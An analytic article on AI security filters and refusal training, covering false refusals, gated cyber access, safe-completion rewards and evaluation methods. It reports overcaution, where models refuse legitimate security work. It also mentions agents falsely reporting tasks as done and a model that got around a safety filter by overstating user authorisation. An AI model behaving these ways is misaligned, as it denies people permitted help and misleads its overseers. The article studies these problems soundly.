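Filters block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones and some with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic tells even approved users to expect some blocks on work their tier allows. Neither company says how often this happens, so it is hard to know how many ordinary developers are affected.

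For threat models, a filter would have to be extremely accurate to be worth having. In the earlier example of 1,000 senders, a filter that blocked all 10 malicious ones would prevent one unit of harm, but if it also blocked two of the 990 honest ones, two units of benefit would be lost.

OpenAI replies that it expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and that it will keep adjusting them. Starting with strict safeguards makes sense for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, but much less for questions about how to design an invoicing app, because a weaker model could give an attacker much the same list of threats.

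These checks are a greater burden for developers who work alone. A company can hand the forms to an administrator, but the invoicing developer would have to pay for a plan, show a passport, perhaps buy a hardware key, and describe "security work" that may amount to one evening a month. Anthropic's examples of eligible individuals are researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, so someone who sells invoicing software may not qualify.

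O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford compliance contracts, while the independent maintainers whose software those companies depend on still face automated searches for flaws. This criticism is fair for GPT-6 Cyber's first release but weaker for the lower tiers. Maintainers can apply to Anthropic as individuals, and OpenAI gives selected maintainers of critical projects conditional access to its code-scanning tool. Neither arrangement helps the invoicing developer, who is better served if threat models, code review and fixes need no approval.

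Verification also makes an account more attractive to thieves. The hacker described earlier, who used stolen API keys for a month, could have done more with keys from an approved red team. Making keys expire within seven days and restricting them to approved networks both limit this risk. From 1 September, OpenAI required individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber to sign in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey protects well against fake login pages, but less against malicious software on a computer where the user has already signed in, and not at all against an approved employee who misuses their access.

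Catching that employee depends largely on the provider monitoring conversations, which reduces privacy. Conversations about security may contain source code and unfixed weaknesses, so stored copies would be valuable to an intruder. OpenAI said in April that its more permissive models may come with limits on zero data retention, an arrangement in which the provider doesn't keep conversations. That is a reasonable condition for help with writing exploits. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, which will probably help large customers most. The invoicing developer can leave passwords, keys and real client records out of anything they paste.

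Finally, an attacker who fails every check can still use an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to download and run without an account. OpenAI predicted in February that capable open-weight models would soon be widely available. O'Shei accepts that vetting gives defenders time but thinks the wider software world still has to prepare for anyone being able to get an equivalent model.

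The time can be useful. In an early campaign, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and Riley reports that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of them. But gated access prevents harm only if attackers can't get equally good help elsewhere. It therefore achieves least for simple tasks, and freely available models can probably produce a threat model of a small web app easily.

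### What to tell a developer who is blocked

Suppose the invoicing developer pastes in some code, a filter stops the message, and the developer asks what went wrong. The filter runs outside the model, so the assistant may not know why it stopped the message. The assistant should say so, without inventing a reason or implying that the developer did something wrong. It could reply, "A safety filter seems to have stopped that message. These filters make mistakes, and I can't see what triggered this one. I can still go through the design with you and suggest fixes."

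OpenAI's block message suggests rephrasing the request. This is good advice if the developer asked for more than they needed. For example, a developer who asked for an exploit only to check whether a repair works should ask for a test of the repair instead. The assistant shouldn't help disguise a request for an exploit or split it into parts that the filter might miss.

The assistant should also say whether applying for verified access is worthwhile, which it usually isn't for a threat model. If the developer needs to confirm a suspected flaw and keeps getting blocked, the assistant can point them to the provider's official programme. A Claude user on a paid plan can apply for Defense Access through Anthropic's Verification Portal and, if refused, can reapply after seven days. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders. The assistant shouldn't promise that an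 application will succeed, and it should refer the developer to the current rules because both companies changed theirs during 2026.

A developer who has approval but is still blocked may have a simple administrative problem. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator has to assign the access to a role. Approval also doesn't carry over between organisations, and Anthropic treats a customer's Claude and Claude Console accounts as separate organisations. Individual access covers only one person, so borrowing a colleague's approved login isn't a solution. For a penetration test of the live site, the developer could hire a testing firm that has its own approval for client work.

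A block in the middle of a task needs more care. If OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions pauses an agent, a ChatGPT or Codex user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. An agent that was moving the invoicing app's uploaded receipts to a separate domain might leave some on each domain. Before anyone restarts the task, the assistant should list what it has changed and help the developer check that strangers can't open the receipts on either one.

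## How models are trained for such requests

When OpenAI removed its external filters for approved users, GPT-5.6 Sol still declined nearly all the advanced security requests in the company's benchmark, because OpenAI had trained the model to decline them. The same kind of training determines how a model responds to the invoicing developer when no filter blocks the request.

### From a written policy to a trained reply

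A language model first learns from a very large body of text, which gives it a lot of knowledge about software and attacks on software, but no consistent way of handling requests. Companies add that later. According to Linder and colleagues, a company usually writes a detailed policy first, then trains a model to refuse or flag malicious requests, using examples that people and other models have produced from the policy.

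In the first part of this training, supervised fine-tuning, the company shows the model a request with a preferred reply and adjusts the model to make such replies more likely. In the second part, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and a grader, usually another model called a reward model, scores them. Training then makes replies like the high-scoring ones more common. The company then puts filters around the finished model.

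OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) summarises one such policy. Users may get help with security education, debugging, and "human-led identification of vulnerabilities in code". Prohibited work includes advanced malware, long autonomous hunts for flaws, and chains of exploits against other people's live systems. A threat model of the invoicing app is clearly permitted. "Human-led" is harder to apply, since a developer who tells an agent to search the whole codebase overnight is leading the work only loosely.

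OpenAI gives four reasons a trained model can still depart from its policy. The Model Spec describes behaviour up to about three months ahead of the current models, so training may lag behind it. Training can accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec. No training covers every situation. And a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then fail in new situations. This last problem particularly affects security questions. A model that learned to refuse whenever it saw the word "exploit" would correctly decline to write exploits during training, but would later refuse a developer who asked how to prevent one.

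### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for teaching a model the policy itself. OpenAI first used it on o1, one of its early reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives the model safety-related requests together with the relevant part of the policy, and records the model's reasoning and answers. The reasoning therefore refers to the policy.
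3. A grader with access to the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the rest and fine-tunes the model on them, so the model has to learn to recall rules that it can no longer see.
4. During reinforcement learning, the same grader scores the model's answers to more requests, which teaches the model to use its reasoning more effectively.

If the invoicing developer's message were one of the requests, the model in step 2 would receive it together with the cybersecurity policy. It might reason that a full answer is fine because the policy allows help with securing software and the developer hasn't asked for an attack. After training, it should reason in much the same way without being given the policy.

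Earlier methods used the policy only to label replies as good or bad, and the model had to infer the rule from the labels. After a hundred examples of refusing requests that mentioned attacks, it could easily learn that mentioning attacks was the problem. Deliberative alignment also gives the model the reasons. It needs no replies written by people, so a company can produce training examples cheaply. However, the same grader selects the examples and awards the rewards, so if it wrongly rates questions about upload forms as dangerous, the later step will not correct the error.

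OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting attempts to get around its rules and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. This is encouraging because a model can easily improve on either measure by getting worse on the other. But o1 was also better at reasoning in general, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

### Safe completions

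In the original form of deliberative alignment, the model still had to choose between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that this choice can depend on wording. They gave o3, a later OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical figures about igniting fireworks material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one.

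The OpenAI researchers wanted the decision to depend on what the answer contains, and OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The test is now whether the reply would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. For example, a model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions. Intent still matters when a user clearly states a wish to do harm.

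The training builds on deliberative alignment. In the fine-tuning examples, the model chooses among three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a "safe completion" that gives general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself briefly and suggests alternatives. During reinforcement learning, two graders read the request and the final answer, and the reward is

r = h · s

Here s is the safety score, which runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation of the policy to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score, h, also runs from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering good alternatives or a well-explained refusal.

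The table applies the rule to three possible replies to "I built this. Where could it be attacked?" The scores are invented, but they follow the published definitions.

| Reply | Safety (s) | Helpfulness (h) | Reward (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ranked threat model with fixes | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A flat refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A working exploit against the live site | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

The threat model scores highest by far. The refusal is safe but almost useless to the developer. The exploit scores zero, however helpful it is, because its helpfulness is multiplied by a safety score of zero.

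No reply can score below zero, so the worst possible exploit scores only slightly less than a flat refusal, which gets 0.05. Suppose the developer asks for a proof of concept, and the grader would give a full answer 1 point 40% of the time and zero otherwise. Writing it would score 0.4 on average, so a model that could only write it or refuse would learn to take the risk. But a reply that explains the flaw and provides a fix and a test might reliably score 0.6, which gives the model a reason to choose this more cautious answer.

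The result also depends heavily on the safety grader. Suppose it rated a ranked list of weak points as too useful to attackers and gave the threat model a safety score of 0.3. The reward would drop to 0.285. Vague advice to "keep your software up to date and use strong passwords", with a safety score of 1 and a helpfulness score of 0.3, would earn a higher reward of 0.3. The model would learn to be vague about security even without a rule requiring it.

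Graders can't check who owns the app, so the same reply to the same message earns the same reward whether the sender is an honest developer or a liar. Graders may also fail to notice a bad threat model. Shostack complained that the one Claude wrote looked credible to a non-expert, and a grader without much security knowledge might give such an answer full marks for helpfulness.

### What the experiments found

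To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a small reasoning model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which OpenAI had trained to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking, which it had trained to give safe completions. Another model graded the replies to about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names.

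| Human reviewers' judgements | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison: share of replies judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled comparison: judged the more helpful reply | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: share of replies judged safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: judged the more helpful reply | 32% | 56% |

The automated grades mostly showed the same pattern. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. Its unsafe replies also tended to be less harmful. On a separate set of biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe replies could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

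In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model gave slightly more unsafe replies than the refusal-trained one to malicious prompts in the illicit category, which includes cybercrime. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor, since unsafe replies were generally milder after safe-completion training.

The new models may be less useful to honest experts too. GPT-5 declined to give the fireworks figures and offered alternatives, including a list of questions for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. A licensed professional might have preferred o3's full answer. The automated helpfulness scores don't reflect that loss, because they exclude any reply the grader considered unsafe, including o3's. The human comparisons don't have this problem, and the reviewers still found the new models more helpful. But the researchers chose reviewers for their record on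 general knowledge work, so the reviewers might not have noticed if a security answer left out the most important threat.

A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have sections on safe completions, including a separate one for agents. This suggests that OpenAI still uses the approach, though the reward formula may have changed. The approach is harder to apply to agents, because an agent could take harmful actions for an hour and then write a polite, harmless final message.

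*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a narrower approach. It steers a model as it writes, making its refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests it refuses. A model that would have mistakenly refused the invoicing developer would still do so, but its reply would be more useful.

### How training produces false refusals

The central technique of deliberative alignment may cause some false refusals. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) argues that when companies build training examples around explicit safety rules, models learn to associate recalling a rule with refusing. If most of the examples in which a model recalls the cybersecurity policy end in a refusal, the model may also recall the policy and refuse when a developer asks about attacks on an invoicing app.

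The paper's remedy is to let the model decide when to look up the rules, as it would with a search tool. Reinforcement learning tended to favour looking them up, so the researchers adjusted the training to counteract that. A model trained this way might answer the invoicing developer without consulting any rules, and look them up only when the developer asked for a proof of concept.

*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that principles written like legal code can make a model too strict, and adds example cases for the model to reason from, much as judges use earlier decisions. This seems promising for ownership claims. A case in which a developer described an app and received a full threat model would let the model decide the invoicing request faster than a general rule about "strategic insights" would. The risk is that a new request can resemble an old case but differ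 in one important fact, such as who owns the site.

Training may also explain why saying "I'm authorised" didn't help the students in the Scale AI study. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may learn to treat such statements as a sign of deception, because people who try to trick models often use them. This is plausible. If 500 training examples contained a claim of authorisation, and testers had written 450 of them to trick the model, the claim would be false 90% of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 senders, only 1% of those who claimed ownership were malicious. If a model trained on the first group then met the second, nearly everyone it distrusted would be honest.

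This is still a hypothesis, because Campbell and colleagues had no access to the training data of the commercial models they studied. If it is right, the problem is worst for agents. Companies often tell a security agent during setup that it has permission to analyse threats. A person who gets a refusal can rephrase the request, but an agent may skip the step and report that the job is done.

The researchers want companies to train models on feedback from needless refusals and to let them take more of the conversation into account. They give no figures for how much harmful compliance this would cause, but it would probably cause some, because a model that learned to accept every claim of authorisation would also accept false ones.

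### What fewer refusals cost

The biology figures in the GPT-5.6 system card show both kinds of error. For that model, OpenAI added training data around the cases where earlier models had been too strict or too lenient. The table shows how often the models replied safely to severe and dual-use requests, and how often they avoided refusing harmless ones. OpenAI tested the models without their outside filters.

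| Model | Severe requests: safe reply | Dual-use requests: safe reply | Harmless requests: no needless refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused about twice as many harmless requests. The opposite happened between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol: needless refusals fell from 8.3% to 1.1%, while unsafe replies to severe requests rose from 4.2% to 5.7%. These models differ in many other ways, so the table can't isolate the effect of the extra training data, and the 1.5-point rise in unsafe replies may be partly chance.

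Whether this is a good trade depends on who is asking and what could go wrong. If 990 of every 1,000 users are honest and 10 are malicious, as in the earlier example, those changes would mean about 71 fewer needless refusals and 0.15 more unsafe replies. That would be a very good trade for threat models of small web apps. In biology, that increase in unsafe replies might be too much, since one pathogen could kill a great many people. A company therefore has good reason to set different limits for different subjects, and even for different requests within cybersecurity.

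A better model can also reduce both kinds of error. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to unsafe requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. So a false refusal that a provider blames on safety may only reflect the limits of its current model.

### Training the filters

Companies train the filters outside their models in much the same way as the models themselves, starting with a written policy. Anthropic, which calls its filters constitutional classifiers, first writes a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content. This document is separate from the constitution that guides Claude's general behaviour. A language model then generates many examples of both kinds, and Anthropic trains the filters to tell them apart. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a filter trained only on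 attacks might learn to block anything about security.

OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about cybersecurity or biology. If it is, a slower model that OpenAI trained to reason about safety identifies which kind of threat, if any, the reply falls under, and blocks the reply if that kind is high-risk. The classifier would probably flag the invoicing developer's question as cybersecurity, and the second model should then allow the answer.

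The two larger GPT-5.6 models have another kind of filter, which monitors the model's internal activations while it writes. When their pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the reply and runs a separate check, then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI must train a separate filter for each.

On a deliberately difficult test set, the combined system caught 94.8% of the risky biology examples but only 81.6% of the cybersecurity ones. OpenAI worries less about occasional misses in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange had an independent 18.4% chance of getting through, five in a row would all get through about once in 5,000 attempts. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because a method that gets past a filter once is likely to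 work again, so OpenAI concentrates on finding methods that work across many different requests. These figures count only the risky examples, so they don't measure how many honest developers the filters would stop.

For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the filters so that the two are less likely to share a weakness. Each layer can still hide a failure in the other. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version of that model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when its outside filters were off. Earlier models had refused in the same test. Versions with all their safeguards on refused every time, so an ordinary user would have seen no difference. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off.

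### Removing the attack material

A company can also try to keep a model from learning about attacks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, amid growing fear of AI-powered hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it released the weights. Moonshot says it has reduced the model's hacking ability.

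Removing data can probably reduce that ability only partly, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and careful reasoning. Moonshot could hardly remove those from a model it wanted to be good at coding.

Removing data makes more sense for open-weight models than for hosted ones. Nobody can make a person running a downloaded model use a filter, and Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can train the refusals out of such a model. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work, though someone with their own collection of attack material could try.

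For defensive help, training a model to decline harmful requests has a clear advantage over removing its knowledge of attacks, because the model can still use that knowledge. It can draw on what it knows about how criminals forge payment notifications to explain why the invoicing app should check signatures, and still decline to forge a notification. If the company removes attack material instead, how much defenders lose depends on what it counts as attack material. Removing a typical article about a break-in removes its description of the flaw, how the attackers used it and how the owners repaired it.

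The invoicing developer would probably lose little. Ordinary guides for web developers cover forged notifications, guessable links and missing permission checks, so Kimi K3.1 Pro can presumably still list them. A defender who needs to analyse malicious software or judge whether an obscure flaw is exploitable could lose much more. We can't tell how much either would lose from a drop in hacking ability alone, because a model could get worse at breaking into systems and still be just as good at spotting a missing ownership check.

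The two approaches also fail differently. A model with gaps in its knowledge may write a confident threat model that leaves out a serious threat, and unlike a refusal, this gives the developer no sign that anything is missing. But removing data doesn't teach a model to refuse anything, so it shouldn't make the model more suspicious of a developer who writes "payload" or "I built this".

Removal is also hard to reverse for people who have earned more access. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a more permissive model that OpenAI can offer to vetted customers while its general models decline such work. Moonshot could verify a tester's identity and contract, but its released model would still lack the knowledge the company had removed.

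## How to test whether a model gets this right

To judge whether a model handles security requests well, a tester needs to know how often it refuses, how often it helps with things it should decline, how good its threat models are, and whether its answers change only when they should. The refusal rate isn't enough by itself, because an assistant that turned away everyone who mentioned attacks would look very safe but be no use to the invoicing developer.

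### The measures

The tester starts by sorting requests according to what the assistant ought to do. Legitimate requests might include a threat model of the invoicing app, a code review and the two-account test. Requests to decline might include a working exploit for a competitor's live site. Two rates follow:

False refusal rate = legitimate requests the assistant refuses or a filter blocks ÷ all legitimate requests

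Harmful compliance rate = requests where the assistant gives help it should have withheld ÷ all requests where it should have withheld help

An assistant can easily get either rate to zero if the other doesn't matter, and can even get both to zero without being any good. The figures for these three assistants are invented.

| Assistant | False refusals | Harmful compliance | Experts' threats found |
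|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers everyone in full | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Tells everyone to update their software and use strong passwords | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The last column is what exposes the third assistant. To fill it in, security experts read the same description of the app that the assistant gets and write their own list of threats. The tester then calculates:

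Recall = threats on the experts' list that the answer includes ÷ all threats on the experts' list

Precision = valid threats in the answer ÷ all threats in the answer

If the experts list 12 threats and the assistant lists 10, of which 8 are valid and 6 are on the experts' list, recall is 50% and precision is 80%. Precision includes the two valid threats that the experts missed, because such threats can be important. At Okta, Claude's second list was mostly irrelevant, but its most useful item was a threat that the developer had overlooked. A tester who marked every unmatched item as wrong would have penalised it. Somebody therefore has to judge whether each unmatched item is valid, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

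Recall also treats all threats alike. An answer that finds six minor threats and misses the stolen admin password gets the same 50% as one that finds the six worst. To fix this, the experts can weight each threat by the harm it could do, and the tester can divide the weight of the threats found by the total weight. The experts should also check the proposed fixes, because identifying a threat doesn't make the developer safer if the fix is useless.

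Experts disagree, so it helps to have two of them list threats separately and score one list against the other. If the second expert finds only 60% of the threats the first found, 60% is a respectable score for a model.

A more direct test would be to give developers an app with known flaws, let them follow the assistant's advice and count the flaws that remain. Campbell and colleagues want evaluations to include a similar measure, which they call operational impact: the effect on the user's actual task. Such tests are slow and expensive, which is probably why testers more often count refusals.

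If a developer asks for a code review and exploits but gets only the review, the answer is partial and should be counted as neither a refusal nor a full success. Campbell and colleagues distinguished flat denials, denials with an explanation and generic guidance, but combined all three into one refusal figure. A tester measuring graduated disclosure would do better to label each part of a request as something to give or withhold, and calculate the two rates over the parts.

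### Deciding which refusals are false

A false refusal rate depends on who decided which requests should be refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains that Fable's filters deliberately block some benign and borderline requests because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors and Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin. The company counts a block as a false positive only if the filter wasn't intended to block that kind of use.

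An honest researcher whose request falls inside the margin hasn't suffered a false positive by that definition, but has suffered a false refusal by the definition above. Both counts are useful. Anthropic's count measures whether the filter follows the policy, and the count of false refusals measures how much the policy hinders honest people. A company that tracked only the first could reduce its error rate simply by widening the margin.

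The invoicing developer's code review is an easy case under either count. Anthropic intends Fable 5.1 to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels, including general use, so blocking the review would be a mistake by Anthropic's standard.

The denominator also matters. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. That figure includes correct blocks and is a share of all sessions, most of which have nothing to do with security, so it isn't a false refusal rate. If 40 of every 1,000 sessions were about security and the filter interrupted 30 of them and no others, it would trigger in 3% of all sessions but 75% of security sessions.

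### What the published tests measure

Many older safety benchmarks counted every refusal as a success. Campbell and colleagues describe two that moved away from this. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test suite from Meta, reported a false refusal rate for cybersecurity, using synthetic capture-the-flag-style exercises. FORTRESS, from 2025, made an important improvement by measuring both needless refusals and successful attempts to get around safeguards for the same model.

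Anthropic tests its coding agent, Claude Code, on both malicious requests and dual-use or benign ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports that the model refused 96.72% of malicious requests, compared with 83.31% for Claude Opus 4.6. The share of malicious requests not refused fell from about one in six to one in thirty. The new model succeeded on 92.75% of dual-use and benign requests, which was comparable with earlier models.

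That last figure, 92.75%, combines benign and dual-use requests, which a tester or the invoicing developer would want to see separately. If there were equal numbers of each, the model could have helped with every benign request and 85.5% of the dual-use ones, or the reverse.

Results for later models show why a test has to report both how often a model refuses malicious requests and how often it refuses legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. The first result alone would look like progress. In September, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models and continued to help with dual-use and benign security tasks.

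For biology, OpenAI publishes three figures, and GPT-6 Astra's results reversed the trade-off seen in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Safe replies to severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, and safe replies to dual-use requests rose from 91.1% to 97.0%. Needless refusals of harmless requests doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. With 990 honest users and 10 malicious ones, that would mean about 11 more needless refusals and roughly 0.5 fewer unsafe replies, a trade-off that is easier to defend for pathogens than for threat models.

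For cybersecurity, OpenAI instead reports a single safety score. Each response or series of actions gets a score from 0 (clearly disallowed) to 1 (safe and allowed). OpenAI averages the scores within each of eight sources, then averages the eight results. Three of the sources are real chats, two are artificial environments for agents, and three are environments built from records of real use. These last three are new and much more realistic than the older artificial environments.

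An average of averages can hide a bad result. A model with perfect scores on seven sources and 0.2 on the eighth would still get 0.9 overall. A needless refusal presumably also counts as "safe", so the score can't show whether the model refused to help the invoicing developer.

OpenAI uses a different set of tests to measure how much defensive work a model completes with and without Daybreak Blue, the access tier for approved defenders.

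| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard / Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard / Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing proof-of-concept exploits | 5% / 90% | 2.4% / 92% |
| Authorised attacks to test defences | 8% / 66% | 7.4% / 76.9% |

With Blue, both models also completed all of the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. But on OpenAI's benchmark of advanced requests, which tested the same access with different requests, Blue raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate by only half a percentage point. A defender who had seen only that benchmark might have decided not to apply, even though Blue greatly helps anyone who needs to prove that a flaw is real.

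### Testing against the written rules

A company can also test whether a model follows the company's published rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for the Model Spec. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 clauses, each with a note on what would count as following the clause. Models helped write the conversations and notes, and at least one researcher reviewed each conversation. To check the notes, the researchers wrote example replies, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked for cases where a verdict based on the note differed from the human label.

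The grader is another model, GPT-5 Thinking. It reads the Model Spec, the conversation, the reply and the note, and gives a score from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and only a median score of 6 or 7 is a pass.

| Model | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The model that did the grading also got the best score. It may well deserve that score, but it could also miss mistakes that it makes itself, or give higher scores to replies that sound like its own. Its two-point lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking amounts to about 12 conversations. Adding a second grader from another company would be an easy way to check whether the ranking holds.

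Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the test doesn't weight conversations by importance or by how often they occur. They call it a low-resolution view, and each clause gets only two or three conversations on average. A model could badly break the rule about assuming good intentions when it answers security questions without changing its total score. The conversations are also simple and everyday, with no tricks or agents, and the older models were trained under earlier versions of the rules.

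This kind of test would suit the invoicing developer's request if someone added enough cases. A grader can check a rule as specific as "Never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse", and 50 conversations about different products would test it far more thoroughly than three.

### The same request with and without the claim

These totals don't show why a model answered as it did. To find out, a tester can write each request twice, once with "I built this" and once without, change nothing else, and send each version in a new conversation. Irregular's two requests with different openings were one such pair.

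In an invented test of 200 pairs, all asking for threat models, the results are as follows.

| | Refused without the claim | Answered without the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Refused with the claim | 8 | 30 |
| Answered with the claim | 12 | 150 |

The assistant refused 38 requests (19%) with the claim and 20 (10%) without it. In 158 pairs the outcome was the same both times, so only the other 42 can show whether the claim helped or hurt. If the claim made no difference, those 42 should split about evenly, but the assistant refused only with the claim in 30 of them and only without it in 12.

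McNemar's test measures how surprising such a split is. With b for the pairs refused only with the claim and c for the pairs refused only without it, the statistic is

(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (30 − 12)² ÷ 42 ≈ 7.7

If the claim had no effect, a value this large would turn up about once in 180 tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The best estimate is that the claim adds 9 percentage points to the refusal rate, but anything from about 3 to 15 would fit the data.

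Models often answer the same message differently, so some of the 42 pairs would have differed even if both messages had been identical. This random variation could account for all 12 of the reversed pairs and about 12 of the other 30, but not for the gap between the two groups. Sending the unclaimed version twice would show how large the variation is.

The claim may not be the cause, because any extra sentence at the start might make this model more cautious. The tester can check by adding an irrelevant sentence, such as "I'm having coffee", to the start of a third version. If the 200 pairs are 10 basic requests with the product names changed, they aren't 200 independent pieces of evidence, and the figure of once in 180 implies far more certainty than the test supports.

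The result also doesn't show how the model interpreted the claim of ownership. The model might have learned to distrust people who claim ownership, or the claim might have made the request seem to be about a real system instead of a textbook example. Each explanation would need a different fix. A company could compare the model's responses to "I built this", "my colleague built this" and "this is an imaginary app", but this would only rule explanations out, and there may be others that nobody has thought of.

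A statistic near zero can mislead too. If 21 pairs had gone one way and 21 the other, McNemar's statistic would be exactly zero, yet the assistant would have refused one version and answered the other in 42 of 200 pairs, with no important difference between the versions. The tester should therefore also report the share of pairs that differ, (b + c) ÷ n, which is 21% in both cases. The claim might also change the quality of the answer when neither version is refused, so recall is worth comparing as well.

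Some changes ought to alter the answer, and a model could pass every test so far by ignoring what users say. The tester therefore needs a second set of pairs in which the difference matters, such as a test of the developer's own local copy and the same test of a competitor's live site. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right:

Pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right ÷ all pairs

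An assistant that always refuses would get half of the individual answers right and none of the pairs. SudoBench scored its office tasks by pair.

What counts as a good result depends on how risky the request is. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Accepting such a claim is harmless when the request is for a threat model, but a fault when it is for an attack on a live server. A single overall acceptance rate would combine these cases, while test pairs at several levels of risk would separate them.

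### Longer conversations

Many tests consist of one message and one reply, but a determined attacker reads the reply and tries again. OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that adjust their approach during a conversation and get a set number of attempts. The model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt.

This standard is severe because a model that failed independently in 1% of attempts would get through 50 without a failure only about 60% of the time. The grader must be equally reliable. If the model never failed but the grader wrongly marked 1% of its replies as unsafe, the results would look the same. In its report on GPT-5.6, OpenAI acknowledged that this test requires a robust grader as well as a robust model, and called the results directional.

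A test should also include long conversations with honest users. The tester could write out the invoicing developer's week of separate questions and record the first message, if any, at which the assistant becomes evasive. The tester could then ask for the same material in a single message and compare the results. Yang and colleagues found that even benign questions got fewer full answers after a gradual build-up, which a test with only attackers would not have shown.

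### Agents

An agent's final message may be the least important thing to grade, so OpenAI's tests of agents score their actions too.

For the invoicing app, a tester could set up two versions of a sealed copy with invented customers and tell the agent it is working in a test copy. The settings contain what looks like the payment company's live key in the first version and an ordinary test key in the second. A good agent stops and asks a question in the first version and carries on in the second. An agent that stops in both is being cautious for no reason, and the log shows whether it looked at the settings at all.

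Testers can also use the log to compare what the user authorised with what the agent took to be authorised. While monitoring its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found the model working around a safety filter or a broken permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few similar cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and in each the model was trying to finish the user's task.

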